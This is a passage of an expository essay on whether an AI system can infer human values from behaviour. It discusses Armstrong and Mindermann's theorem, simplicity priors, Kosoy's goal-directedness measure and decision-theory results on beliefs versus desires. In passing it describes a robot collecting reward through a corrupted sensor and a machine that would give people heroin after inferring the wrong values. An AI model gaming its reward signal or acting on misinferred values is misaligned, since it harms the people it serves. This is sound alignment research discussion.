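The general result works the same way. Suppose a machine's policy achieves a total value V according to some reward function R, where the best possible total is B and the worst is W. Its regret is B − V. If the true reward function is −R instead, the machine achieves −V when it could have achieved −W, so its regret is V − W. The two regrets add up to B − W, which doesn't depend on V, so at least one of them must be at least half of B − W, whatever the machine does. If we choose the R with the largest gap between best and worst, this gap is also the largest regret that any policy could have. Every policy's worst-case regret is therefore at least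 half of the maximum.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, had already proved this for a different problem. They considered a machine that receives its rewards through a faulty sensor, such as a household robot that gets a perfect score for standing in the shower because the water has short-circuited something. If the sensor can be faulty in any way, every true reward function has a mirror image that, with a matching fault, produces the same readings. The robot therefore can't tell from its readings whether it should stand in the shower or bake cakes. Armstrong and Mindermann replaced the sensor with the human planner. By Theorem 1, both R and −R fit whatever the person does, so watching her doesn't lower the bound.

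This bound concerns the worst case across all the reward functions that fit, so it applies even to a machine that is built on a correct guess about the person's values and acts on them perfectly. It shows only that the machine's success is not guaranteed. The coin flip is the best choice only for designers who want to limit the worst case or who have no reason to favour one food. Designers who thought cake was even slightly more likely to be the good one would do better on average by stocking it.

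### Is the theorem trivial?

An obvious objection is that Theorem 1 works only because it allows absurd planners. Nobody thinks people reliably do the opposite of what they want, so why should it matter that someone who did would behave the same way?

Armstrong and Mindermann agree that the result is unsurprising when nothing restricts the planner, and Everitt and colleagues make a similar remark about their own theorem. One reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS saw little new in the theorem after the work of Everitt and colleagues, and recommended putting more emphasis on the paper's argument that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

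I think the objection is right about the proof but wrong about the conclusion. The theorem establishes that an observer needs some restriction on planners or rewards to learn anything about values from behaviour, but not how large that restriction has to be or how hard it is to find. People who cite the theorem sometimes leave out the condition that nothing is assumed about rationality. For example, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) write in the introduction to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that "It is not possible to infer preferences from our behavior alone". This is true if "alone" means without any such assumptions, but a reader could easily take it to mean that behaviour tells us next to nothing.

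A mild assumption about which of the four planners in the table are likely can let an observer infer a lot about the woman's values from one choice. Suppose the observer thinks it is 90 per cent likely that she picks what she values more, 1 per cent likely that she picks what she values less, 5 per cent likely that she always picks cake and 4 per cent likely that she always picks salad. If the observer initially has no idea which food she values more, seeing her take the cake should make the observer 94 per cent confident that she values cake more.

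A second observer who swapped the 90 and the 1 would become 94 per cent confident that she values salad more. Beforehand, both observers gave her a 50.5 per cent chance of taking the cake, and both are now certain that she would take it again. So we can't tell from her choices which observer started from the right assumption. Most of us would side with the first observer without hesitation, but we would be relying on something other than her choices.

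Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* gives an informal version of the argument. In the comments, he and a reader argued at length about how much the possible reward functions need to be restricted. The reader had picked up a knife that morning and used it to make a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. He thought this was enough to rule out the reversed reward functions, which imply that he wanted to be stabbed, and that a few more everyday examples would rule out most of the other harmful ones. Armstrong replied that rejecting any particular reward function is easy and takes at most one bit of information, but that a great many others remain. He doubted that a few obvious constraints would be enough to leave a safe one and wanted to see the constraints written out, but neither of them showed how many would be needed.

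The difficulty seems to start with writing out the assumptions that link behaviour to values. A natural candidate is that people do better by their own values than they would by acting at random. One commenter asked what would follow if human actions, for reasons we don't yet understand, made a terrible future more likely than random actions would. In that case, a machine that made this assumption would have to conclude that we wanted the terrible future.

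*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* shows precisely what an observer can infer under one restriction on the person's rationality. The observer assumes only that the person learns from experience, so that her average loss compared with the best fixed course of action shrinks towards zero. In a repeated choice like the buffet, the observer can then work out which option is best for her, but cannot reliably work out how much better it is than the others. The assumption helps because it rules out anyone who goes on doing the opposite of what she wants. But it also rules out a woman who gives in to cake every evening for the rest of her life and regrets it each time, and she is the person we most need to distinguish from a woman who simply likes cake.

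A shorter list of planners can also make experiments useful again. Suppose the observer considers only two explanations of the buffet: she values cake and picks what she values, or she values salad but grabs the sweetest thing within reach. If she were offered an unsweetened cake and a honeyed salad, she would take the cake under the first explanation and the salad under the second. This test works because the observer has ruled out every other planner in advance, including one that grabs whatever looks most like dessert.

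Even after we rule out the absurd planners, several reasonable explanations may remain. Armstrong describes a simple agent that presses one button over and over. If an outsider presses a switch, the agent moves to a second button, and if the outsider presses the switch again, it goes back. We know the agent's entire program, but we can still explain its behaviour in several ways. Perhaps it values the first button, and the switch overrides its will, like coercive brain surgery. Perhaps it values the second, and the switch frees it from an irritating obligation. Or perhaps the switch changes which button it enjoys. One commenter proposed treating the agent's behaviour as a malfunction in whichever state damages its evolutionary fitness. This might well give an answer for a living creature, but it assumes that creatures value what helps them survive and reproduce, and plenty of people value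 things that do neither.

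## Does preferring the simplest explanation solve the problem?

It sounds contrived to say that a woman took the cake because she always picks whatever she values least. When several explanations fit the data, scientists normally prefer the simplest. This rule, Occam's razor, might discard the strange planners and leave the sensible one, without anyone having to define what makes a planner sensible.

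Preferring simple explanations does solve a similar problem in prediction. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved a "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no optimisation method beats any other when we average over every possible problem. Prediction has the same difficulty. Suppose a sequence alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 for twenty digits. If we count every possible continuation equally, half have a 0 next and half have a 1, so the pattern gives us no reason to expect either. A learner who prefers simple rules can still expect a 0, because "repeat 01" is shorter than "write 01 ten times, then only 1s". Armstrong and Mindermann note that researchers generally avoid no-free-lunch results in this way, but the main claim of their paper is that it doesn't work for values.

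### Measuring simplicity

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million fair coin flips almost always has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it. For a planner-reward pair, the program has to output both the planner and the reward. A simplicity prior gives an n-bit explanation a starting weight of 2^(−n), so each extra bit halves the weight.

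The length depends on the programming language. A program written in one language will run in another if we put a translator in front of it, so the lengths in two languages never differ by more than the length of a translator. But there is no limit on how long a translator can be, so someone could invent a language in which the program "0" means the sensible pair and every other pair takes billions of bits. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by asking for a "reasonable" one, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

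The choice of language hardly matters for prediction in the long run. Suppose the true theory takes 10 more bits to describe than a rival, so that it starts at odds of about 1,000 to 1 against. If it then predicts ten observations with certainty, and the rival gives each a 50% chance, the odds return to even. But planner-reward pairs with the same policy predict every observation equally well, so a pair that starts out less probable than another stays that way.

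Armstrong's *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment can favour general relativity over the angels, so a physicist keeps whatever odds she started with. This doesn't bother her, because both theories make the same predictions. The choice between them would matter to someone who cared about the welfare of angels, and the choice between reward functions matters in the same way when a machine will act on one. A reader of the essay gives the example of people who have never tried heroin. One theory is that they don't want it. Another is that they do want it, as shown by people who seek it out after trying it, and that avoiding it is a mistake. Both theories can predict the same behaviour, but a machine that acted on the second would start giving people heroin.

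### Two results that are proved

Take the shortest program for any pair that fits the woman's behaviour. Running its planner on its reward function gives her policy. A few more lines of code turn that policy into the zero-reward pair, the greedy pair or the reversed greedy pair. The greedy planner, for instance, is only a loop that remembers the best option so far. The added code has the same length however complicated the woman is. If c is the most that any of these additions costs, then

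K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest pair that fits) + c,

where K stands for Kolmogorov complexity. If the simplest pair takes a million bits and the additions take 50, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,050. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's Proposition 7. The proof relies on their definition of a reasonable language, which is simply one where these operations are cheap, but any ordinary programming language should qualify.

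Proposition 8 deals with reversed pairs. Flipping the signs of the planner and the reward takes at most c bits, and flipping them again restores the original, so

|K(−p, −R) − K(p, R)| ≤ c.

A sensible account of the woman and its exact opposite therefore have comparable complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that complexity "fails to distinguish" between them, which is a stronger claim than the proposition supports. If negating one account to get the other adds 10 bits, the prior favours the shorter account by 2^10, or about 1,000 to 1, and no data will change those odds. A learner choosing between the two would be 99.9 per cent sure of the shorter one, and would be right if that were the sensible one.

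But which program counts as the negated one depends on how we write them. We could write the first as "choose the highest score; cake 1, salad 0" and the second as "choose the lowest score; cake −1, salad 0", and neither would contain an instruction to negate anything. Control engineers often minimise a score, so the second program would look natural to them. The first program is shorter if the language has a short command only for finding the highest score, and the second is shorter if it has one only for the lowest. The 10 bits therefore come from the language and would be the same whatever the person valued. A designer could choose the first language, and probably should, but that amounts to assuming that people pursue what they value. Hardly anyone would object to this small assumption, but it comes from the designer and not from Occam's razor.

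### A conjecture that is argued

Proposition 7 puts an upper limit on the complexity of the degenerate pairs, close to the minimum, but it doesn't establish how complex the sensible pair is. If the sensible pair were the simplest and each degenerate pair were 50 bits longer, the prior would favour the sensible pair over any one of them by about 10^15 to 1. If the sensible pair were instead 1,000 bits longer than each degenerate pair, the prior would favour any one of them over it by about 10^301 to 1.

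Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture (Conjecture 9) that a reasonable pair of planner and reward function is not close to the minimum complexity. By "reasonable" they mean consistent with human judgements about who is being rational. Their three arguments are mostly qualitative because they don't define "reasonable" formally. A formal definition would probably already solve the whole problem.

The first is that human irrationality is very complicated. In one experiment, Dan Ariely and colleagues found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A reasonable pair has to imply how strong this bias, known as anchoring, is for each person and each product, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. In principle, we could use the pair to calculate how much a person loses through her mistakes in every situation she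 might face. This calculation is trivial for the degenerate pairs, because the loss is zero everywhere for the first two and the same at every step for the reversed one. Judging other people's mistakes may be complicated even though it feels easy to us. Recognising a face also feels easy, and it was very hard to program.

The second argument is that a reasonable pair needs information that isn't in the policy. Joan Miller (1984) found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) studied the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people's answers conflict with standard decision theory. Their participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People's statements about their own values can also change with the order of the questions.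 If two observers know everything the woman does but disagree about which of her actions are mistakes, the difference between their pairs must come from the observers.

Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour and haven't found one. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this as evidence, though not proof, that no simple way exists.

### Could the sensible pair be the simplest after all?

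Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who trained as a philosopher, objects that none of this rules out the most important possibility, that the sensible pair is itself the simplest way to generate the behaviour. He calls this the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, and it is consistent with Proposition 7. Every degenerate pair contains the policy. If the shortest program for the policy runs the sensible planner on the sensible reward function, then every degenerate pair contains the sensible pair plus some extra code, and is therefore longer than the sensible pair alone.

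Kokotajlo argues that the first argument for the conjecture leaves out the complexity of the policy. The sensible pair is complicated, but so is the policy, which comes from a huge and messy brain. The argument therefore depends on whether there is a simpler way to generate the same policy. Against the second argument, he says that a program can contain more information than its output without being more complex. For example, the rule "square each number from 1 to 100" contains information about how to continue the list that the list itself lacks, but it is also the shortest way to write the list. The third argument could also be made about physics, which isn't finished either.

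Kokotajlo also objects that the same argument would show that Occam's razor fails for physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by combining initial conditions with laws, much as we explain behaviour by combining a reward function with a planner. A degenerate pair in physics could have empty initial conditions and laws stating that history happens exactly as it did. That pair would be only slightly longer than the simplest one, but it would give terrible answers to "what if" questions. For example, it would imply that posting nuclear launch codes on the internet would have changed nothing, because history is written into the laws.

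Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, accepted part of this. He thought that a search based only on simplicity and fit would probably not find laws of physics that we could trust for "what if" questions. If it did, he would expect the reason to be that the universe really does run on simple laws that hold whatever the starting point, but he would be very surprised if people had a reward function in their heads that drove everything they did. He also argued that many decompositions are about as complex as the correct one, so the correct one is unlikely to be the simplest. Kokotajlo replied that even a small difference in complexity matters, because a theory with an unnecessary twist added is always a little longer than the original, and a search for the simplest theory would never select it.

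Armstrong replied that physicists have a different goal. They want to know what happens and what would have happened under other conditions, which corresponds to finding a person's complete policy. With unlimited data and computing power, they could achieve this. Someone with the same resources who wanted to know the woman's values would still have to split her policy into a planner and a reward function, and Armstrong does not regard that split as a natural fact about the world. Another commenter pointed out that the laws of physics apply at every moment, so we can test them many times within a single history, while we see a person's planner applied to only one reward function. This is a good reason to treat the two cases differently, because a physicist can require a rule that leads from each moment to the next and use the observations to check whether it works.

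Kokotajlo also found Proposition 8 suspicious. He argued that any theory can be inverted twice, so if Occam's razor can't rule out the doubly inverted versions, it ought to be useless everywhere. Armstrong answered that the razor plainly works elsewhere, so values must be different. The example of the angels suggests that both are partly right. Doubly inverted theories exist in every field, but in most fields nobody minds which version they use.

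The last part of the exchange was about whether the sensible pair must be longer than the policy. Armstrong compared the pairs to compressed files. One unpacks into a picture of her policy, and the other into the same picture plus a second, very detailed one showing how large her mistakes are in every situation. If the two pictures are at least partly independent, the second file has to be larger. Kokotajlo objected that this assumes its conclusion, because on his hypothesis the second picture follows from the first and adds almost nothing to the file's length. Armstrong agreed that this was possible, but said that nobody had found a short way of deriving the mistakes from the policy, and took that as evidence against it. This was again the argument from failed searches, the weakest of the three.

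The exchange leaves Conjecture 9 unproved, but a counting argument makes it more plausible than Kokotajlo allows. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no questions about which of the woman's habits are mistakes. There are 2^1000 possible sets of answers but far fewer short programs, so fewer than one set in a thousand can be specified in under 990 bits, even by a program that is given her whole policy. The true set could still be one of the exceptions, but only if some compact fact about how her brain produces her behaviour settled nearly all of the questions at once. This could happen if, for instance, one part of her brain stored what she wanted and another part worked out how to get it.

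Kokotajlo doesn't believe that himself. He suspects that the simplest account of a person's behaviour will have many components, and that people will argue about which ones a machine should respect and which it should improve on. Those arguments may well be philosophical, and comparing the lengths of programs won't settle them.

He does give a good example of simplicity helping. A man says he cares about the poor, but he gives little, and does so publicly and to ineffective charities. We can say that he cares about the poor and add a special excuse for each of these facts, or we can say that he wants people to think he cares. The second account is much simpler, and most of us would believe it. But both accounts assume that he acts to get what he wants. If we reversed both, so that he wants the opposite and acts against his wants, the second would still be simpler. So Occam's razor can choose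 between reward functions once we have a rough idea of the planner, which is a smaller task than finding the planner and the reward function together.

### Counting running time

Program length may be the wrong measure. Brains are finite and have to act quickly, so Kokotajlo expects a speed prior, which also penalises slow programs, to suit them better. It would also exclude some absurd explanations that length alone allows, such as a short program that simulates an entire universe until someone in it happens to write out the woman's policy.

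A speed prior seems to count against the greedy pair, but how much depends on how it measures running time. The greedy planner finds the action with a reward of 1 by trying every action and running the woman's policy each time to see if the action matches. With 1,000 actions, it runs the policy 1,000 times. One of the measures Armstrong and Mindermann consider adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so the repeated runs add only about 10 bits. Another adds the running time itself, so the penalty could be enormous.

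Armstrong and Mindermann show that a programmer can avoid the waste if the planner can read the reward function's source code. When the code only checks whether an action matches the policy, the planner can run the policy once and do what it says. This makes the greedy pair and its reverse almost as fast as the policy itself. The pair whose planner ignores rewards already runs the policy only once. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that all three pairs stay close to the minimum with the time penalty, as they did without it. Reversing a sensible pair also takes very little time, so a speed prior is no better at telling the pair from its opposite.

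Kokotajlo's objection may also apply here, because the sensible pair might be the best combination of short and fast. A speed prior adds a quite plausible assumption about how brains work, but nobody has shown that the prior identifies the right values.

Other repairs also fail. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function doesn't exclude the pair whose reward is zero, and limiting only the complexity of the planner doesn't exclude the greedy pair. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but we can easily build others. For example, the woman might follow a fixed routine in the mornings, whatever her values, and greedily collect a reward of 1 for everything she does in the afternoons. The planner then encodes what she does in the mornings, and the reward function encodes the rest. Armstrong expects that whatever a designer excludes, other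 pairs almost as bad will take its place, until the designer has in effect described the right pair by hand.

### Looking for skilled behaviour

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy thinks that Armstrong and Mindermann are wrong about what behaviour can reveal. Her *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) proposes a measure of how far a policy is the policy of an agent pursuing a goal. The goal takes the form of a utility function, which scores a whole course of events. A goal explains a policy well if it is simple to state and if doing as well by it as the person does is hard. If we take the person's beliefs about the world as known, a simplified version is

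score of a goal = complexity of the simplest policy that does at least as well by it − complexity of the goal.

Imagine a strong chess player, and suppose that complexity includes the cost of computation. These figures are invented:

| What the player might want | Complexity of the goal | Simplest policy that does as well | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To win | 50 | 500 | 450 |
| To make exactly the moves she makes | 500 | 500 | 0 |
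| To lose | 50 | 10 | −40 |
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Winning gets a high score because playing as well as she does is difficult. The contrived goal of making exactly her moves gains nothing, because it is as complicated as her whole way of playing. Losing gets a low score, because anyone who resigns on the first move does better at it than she does. The measure therefore rejects the reversed explanation along with the other degenerate ones, which a simplicity prior alone could not reliably do.

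The example counts computation because, with unlimited time, a very short program can play perfect chess by searching every possible game to the end. Kosoy's 2023 definition uses ordinary Kolmogorov complexity but avoids this difficulty because its agents face a world that could be running any program, and no computer can calculate the ideal policy for that. She expects to replace this eventually with a version that allows for limited computing power.

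The measure's answer depends on assuming that the person is good at pursuing her goals. It selects the goal for which her behaviour is most impressive, so a planner that reliably aims for the worst option is never a serious candidate. Kosoy defends a broader form of this assumption. She thinks apparent irrationality is better explained by limited information or computing power, by random noise, or by errors that shrink as conditions improve, and she points out that people often change their behaviour when they learn that it is irrational. But the woman who has sworn off cake still gives in, even though she knows exactly what her weakness is.

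Kosoy also hoped to prove that a sufficiently capable agent's behaviour determines its goal almost uniquely. She stated a version of this for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which combines a simplicity prior with perfect planning. After a reader questioned it, she agreed the conjecture was "obviously false" as stated. If we take an action the agent never chooses and set the value of everything that would follow it to zero, the agent's utility function changes but its behaviour stays the same. She thinks a weaker version may be true.

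Kosoy herself points out that even a correct version would have a practical problem. She expects the inferred goal to become exact only as the agent approaches perfection, and a perfect agent has no mistakes for a machine to correct. For a less capable agent, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of having a machine pursue it better. Her proposed solution, which she now calls computational superimitation, gives the machine an advantage such as faster computing, but in 2023 she said it was still informal.

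Two related measures also start by assuming a planner. Laurent Orseau and colleagues (2018) put a simplicity prior on utility functions and assumed that an agent takes the best action except for occasional random ones. They used this to estimate whether a system is an agent or "just a device". In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) adapted IRL's maximum-entropy approach, which assumes a particular kind of random error. They explain that they want to measure how far a system can be seen as pursuing a goal, whereas IRL is used to infer which goal it is pursuing.

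A measure based only on the policy still can't distinguish the woman who likes cake from one who regrets eating it but acts and speaks exactly like her. Kosoy suggests that a future version might treat part of a person's inner mental life as something the agent does, so that two women who acted alike but thought differently would no longer have the same policy.

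## Can a false belief or a bias be told apart from an unusual desire?

An observer can rule out the reversed planner by assumption and lose very little, but people seriously disagree about some of the remaining explanations. Suppose a man takes a nine-hour train journey to avoid a one-hour flight. He may think that planes crash often, or he may know that they almost never do but dread that kind of death so much that he'll give up a day to avoid a tiny chance of it. A friend would show him the accident figures if she thought he had the odds wrong, but would help him book the train if she thought he knew them.

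### Trading a belief for a desire

In the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, a person multiplies her beliefs by her desires. For each option, she multiplies the probability of each possible state of the world, such as rain or dry weather, by the utility of what she would get in that state. (Utility plays the same part here as reward did earlier.) She adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total, called its expected utility. Only the products matter, so a higher utility can make up for a lower probability.

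Suppose Ines and Ruth are each deciding whether to take an umbrella. Ines thinks the chance of rain is one half. Ruth thinks it is one quarter, but her utilities are twice as large as Ines's if it rains and two-thirds as large if it stays dry.

| | Ines | Ruth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of rain | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Utility in rain, with umbrella | 3 | 6 |
| Utility in rain, without | −3 | −6 |
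| Utility in dry weather, with umbrella | 3 | 2 |
| Utility in dry weather, without | 6 | 4 |
| Expected utility with umbrella | 3 | 3 |
| Expected utility without | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Both take the umbrella. They would also make the same choice in any other decision that depended on the weather, because the differences cancel: 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 and 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5. The same trick works for any probabilities, as long as no possible state gets a probability of zero. In each state,

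new utility = old utility × old probability / new probability.

If utilities can depend on the weather in any way at all, Ines's choices show that she thinks rain is possible, but not how likely she thinks it is.

Suppose the true probability of rain is 0.25. Ruth is right to take her umbrella, but Ines is making a mistake, because she would get 3 by taking the umbrella and an average of 0.25 × (−3) + 0.75 × 6 = 3.75 by leaving it at home. A helpful assistant should correct Ines and leave Ruth alone, but it couldn't tell them apart from their choices.

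Watching them respond to evidence doesn't necessarily help. Suppose both see a clear sky and know that clear mornings are three times as likely before dry days as before wet ones. By Bayes' rule, Ines's probability of rain falls to 0.25 and Ruth's to 0.1, and both now leave their umbrellas at home.

A forecast that they both trusted completely would let an observer tell Ines and Ruth apart. If it gave a 25 per cent chance of rain, Ines would leave her umbrella at home and Ruth would still take hers. But the observer has to assume that they trust the forecast. A woman who kept taking her umbrella might be like Ruth, or she might be like Ines and think that forecasters are usually wrong.

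*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind, 1983) avoids the question of trust by using hypothetical choices. The choices a person would make if the probabilities were given reveal her utilities, and her actual choices then reveal her beliefs. The method gives a unique answer, but it needs information about choices she may never face.

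### What Savage's theorem assumes

We could also try to find out what Ines and Ruth believe by offering them a bet. Each can choose to receive £10 if it rains or £10 if it stays dry. Ines doesn't mind which, since she thinks the two are equally likely. Ruth doesn't mind either, because she thinks rain is less likely but values £10 more when it rains. If we assume that £10 is worth the same to a person in any weather, we will wrongly conclude that Ruth, like Ines, thinks rain is 50 per cent likely.

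Leonard Savage proved the best-known theorem on inferring beliefs from choices in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). If a person's preferences satisfy his axioms, they fit exactly one set of probabilities, along with a utility function that is unique apart from its zero point and unit. This is consistent with the example of Ines and Ruth because, as *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out, the uniqueness depends on an implicit assumption that the same outcome has the same utility in every state. A person's preferences can satisfy the axioms even when this assumption is false. Ruth's preferences are identical to Ines's, so if Ines's satisfy the axioms, Ruth's do too.

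Robert Aumann raised this problem in a 1971 letter to Savage. He described a man whose wife is about to have a dangerous operation. The man might prefer a bet that pays if she survives to a bet on a coin toss, even if he thinks her chances are no better than even, because money would mean little to him if she died. We could try to fix this by counting "£10 with his wife alive" and "£10 after her death" as different outcomes. But then neither outcome can occur in both states, and Savage's theorem relies on comparing options that give the same outcome in every state.

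Even when money is all that matters, it may be unclear which outcomes have a constant value across circumstances. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane (1990) gave an example with two currencies in *State-Dependent Utilities*, shown here with invented exchange rates. Tomorrow a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 200 yen. A trader thinks the two rates are equally likely and values a dollar the same at either rate. She therefore values 100 yen at the first rate as much as 200 yen at the second. An analyst who assumes that dollars have a constant value will correctly infer that she gives each rate a probability of 1/2. If the analyst assumes instead that yen have a constant value, the same choices imply that she gives the 100-yen rate a probability of 2/3. Under either assumption, the analyst gets a unique answer that predicts her trades perfectly.

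Karni and Schmeidler's *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* gives axioms within Savage's framework that allow utilities to depend on events. The probabilities are then no longer unique, and selecting one set required a separate argument based on economic theory.

*Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that two descriptions of a person can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent, so choosing between them is not like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. That seems right for Ines and Ruth, because they would give different answers if we asked them how likely it was to rain, and only one of them would be surprised by how often it stayed dry.

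### A bias that looks like a different taste

People can also misjudge what has already happened to them. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who chooses repeatedly among several options. Each option succeeds at a fixed rate that the user has to learn from experience.

Suppose Tom eats at one of two restaurants every week. After each meal, he uses Bayes' rule to update his beliefs about how likely he is to enjoy eating at that restaurant. He chooses where to go by Thompson sampling, which means that he draws a plausible value of this probability for each restaurant from his current beliefs and goes to the one with the higher draw. An AI system sees where he eats, but not whether he enjoys the meals.

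Tom's memory distorts his experience in a fixed way. He remembers a good meal as good with probability u, and a bad meal as good with probability v. If m is a restaurant's true success rate, the rate he remembers is

n = u·m + v(1 − m).

Suppose u = 0.9, v = 0.2, and the restaurants' true success rates are 0.5 and 0.8. Tom remembers the worse restaurant's success rate as 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55, and the better one's as 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76.

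Suppose Sam has an accurate memory and chooses between two restaurants whose true success rates are 0.55 and 0.76. If Sam starts with the same beliefs as Tom and chooses in the same way, the system cannot tell them apart, however long it watches. When they remember the same history, they have the same beliefs, so Tom is as likely as Sam to pick a given restaurant. Tom is also as likely as Sam to remember the meal there as good. Every possible history is therefore as likely for Tom as for Sam after the next visit and, by the same reasoning, after every later one.

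Therefore, no method that uses only their choices can do better than guessing. Biechy and colleagues checked this in six simulated settings with 500 choices per user. Their machine-learning classifiers identified the biased user correctly between 49.5 and 50.3 per cent of the time. An observer who could also see the real outcomes learned which user was which.

The theorem itself shows only that a bias can look like a different environment. But if a success is a meal that Tom enjoys, a different environment may just mean different tastes. The system could wrongly infer that Tom has an accurate memory and enjoys the worse restaurant a bit more, and the better one a bit less, than he really does.

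With these numbers the error is fairly harmless. The better restaurant still looks better, but the gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.21, so the system might wrongly advise Tom that the better restaurant isn't worth a higher price. The error is more serious if u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, values that Biechy and colleagues used in one of their simulations. Tom would then remember the worse restaurant's success rate as 0.55 and the better one's as 0.40, so he would come to prefer the worse restaurant, and a system that relied on his choices would recommend it.

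The theorem also assumes that the observer has no other information about the success rates. If a success were a train arriving on time, the observer could check Tom's choices against the railway's records and notice a mismatch, but it has no such records of how often Tom enjoys his dinner.

The theorem doesn't cover confirmation bias, the paper's main concern, because that bias is not a fixed distortion. In the paper's model, the surer Tom is that a restaurant is good, the more likely he is to remember a bad meal there as a good one. The paper proves that a user with this bias can get stuck on a worse option forever. In a simulation with four options and 1,000 choices, the biased user had 17 times as much regret as an unbiased one. The paper leaves open whether an observer could identify confirmation bias just by watching, but it shows that an observer who interferes with the feedback sometimes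 can.

### Mistakes that bets can reveal

Many economists have been reluctant to allow for mistakes, fearing that a theory that allows them could explain any behaviour. Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, argue that choices can reveal both preferences and mistakes if the economist makes a few reasonable assumptions.

Their method starts by assuming just enough about preferences for bets to reveal beliefs. The economist then compares those beliefs with the objective probabilities and, if they differ, looks for a general theory of the mistake that also explains the person's behaviour elsewhere.

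For example, a woman sees a fair coin land heads six times in a row. She can then choose between two bets. One gives her a 55 per cent chance of winning a dollar if the next flip is heads, and the other a 45 per cent chance if it is tails. She bets on tails. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must wrongly think that tails is more likely. After six tails in a row, she bets on heads. This looks like the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a result is "due" when it hasn't come up for a while.

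We could also suppose that her beliefs are correct and that she likes to bet on a change. Köszegi and Rabin call such preferences "wacky", but they also have a better argument against this explanation. Suppose that after six heads she asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, and that after six tails she asks for the reverse. If she believes in the gambler's fallacy, she is trying to get blueberries, so she must like them more. If she just likes betting on a change, we can't tell from her requests which fruit she prefers. Assuming that she is mistaken therefore helps us learn what she wants.

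The method assumes that a dollar is worth the same in every state, which is the same kind of assumption that Savage's theorem relies on. Köszegi and Rabin acknowledge this and point out that even theories of perfectly rational people need assumptions that no choice can test. In their most extreme example, a woman always chooses cake over a painful death, but would be happiest if someone imposed a painful death on her without giving her a choice. Her choices could never refute this, because they only show what she prefers when she has a choice.

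The assumption that money is worth the same to someone whichever outcome occurs is very safe for coin tosses, because nobody's life is different after heads than after tails. It is less safe for rain, and Aumann's example shows that it can fail completely when the event is the survival of someone we love. But the beliefs we most want to know about often concern events that change what money is worth to people.

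Köszegi and Rabin also use bets to find out what people believe about their own future choices, which could help us understand procrastination. Suppose a student can write an essay today with 10 units of effort or tomorrow with 12, and she puts it off. She may have a discount factor of 0.7 per day, which makes tomorrow's 12 units count as only 8.4 today. Or she may be biased towards the present and count everything after today at 70 per cent, however far away it is, which also turns 12 into 8.4.

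We can distinguish these explanations by asking her a week earlier which day she would prefer. If she discounts steadily, she will still choose the later day. If she is biased towards the present, both burdens shrink by the same proportion, to 7 and 8.4, so she will choose the earlier day but change her mind when it arrives.

Suppose she does change her mind. We can ask her in advance to bet a small sum on what she will do. If every term she bets that she will write the essay on the earlier day and loses, she has a false belief about herself. If she correctly bets that she will put it off, she doesn't have that false belief, but we still don't know whether she has a bias or an unusual desire. Her plan may express what she values, with a bias getting in the way when the day comes, or she may want a free afternoon more than anything else whenever she could have one. A deposit may not settle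 the question, because she might pay one to hold herself to the plan and then pay to get out of it on the day.

We could ask the student whether she regards the delay as a mistake. Nielsen's *When Choices Are Mistakes* reports a similar laboratory experiment with lotteries. Participants first reported which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow. Many of those who later broke these rules changed their choices when given the chance. This is quite good evidence that they saw the original choices as mistakes, but it counts against those choices only if people's second thoughts reflect their values better than their first ones. Economists have proposed more general rules for deciding which choices to discount, which need a similar justification.

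### When the goal is known

An observer who already knows what someone wants can infer that person's beliefs from their choices. Professional tennis is a good place to try this, because the server presumably wants to win.

Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, used point-by-point records that volunteers compiled from professional matches. They focused on ten server-receiver pairs among six former world number ones, including Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic. They assumed that the server's only goal was to win the current game.

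A server can aim to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. For each pair of players, the researchers estimated how often each kind of serve landed in and how often the server then won the point. If both players play as well as they can against each other and the server mixes all three directions, each direction should give him the same chance of winning, because he should use a better one more often. The researchers found significant differences between directions for most pairs. They then worked backwards through the possible scores to find the best serve in each situation.

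They also asked what each server would have to believe about his chances if his actual serves were to make sense. The table shows some of their results. They inferred the beliefs by assuming that the server plans for the whole game.

| Server and receiver | Chance of winning a game by inferred beliefs | Estimated actual chance | Chance with the best serves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
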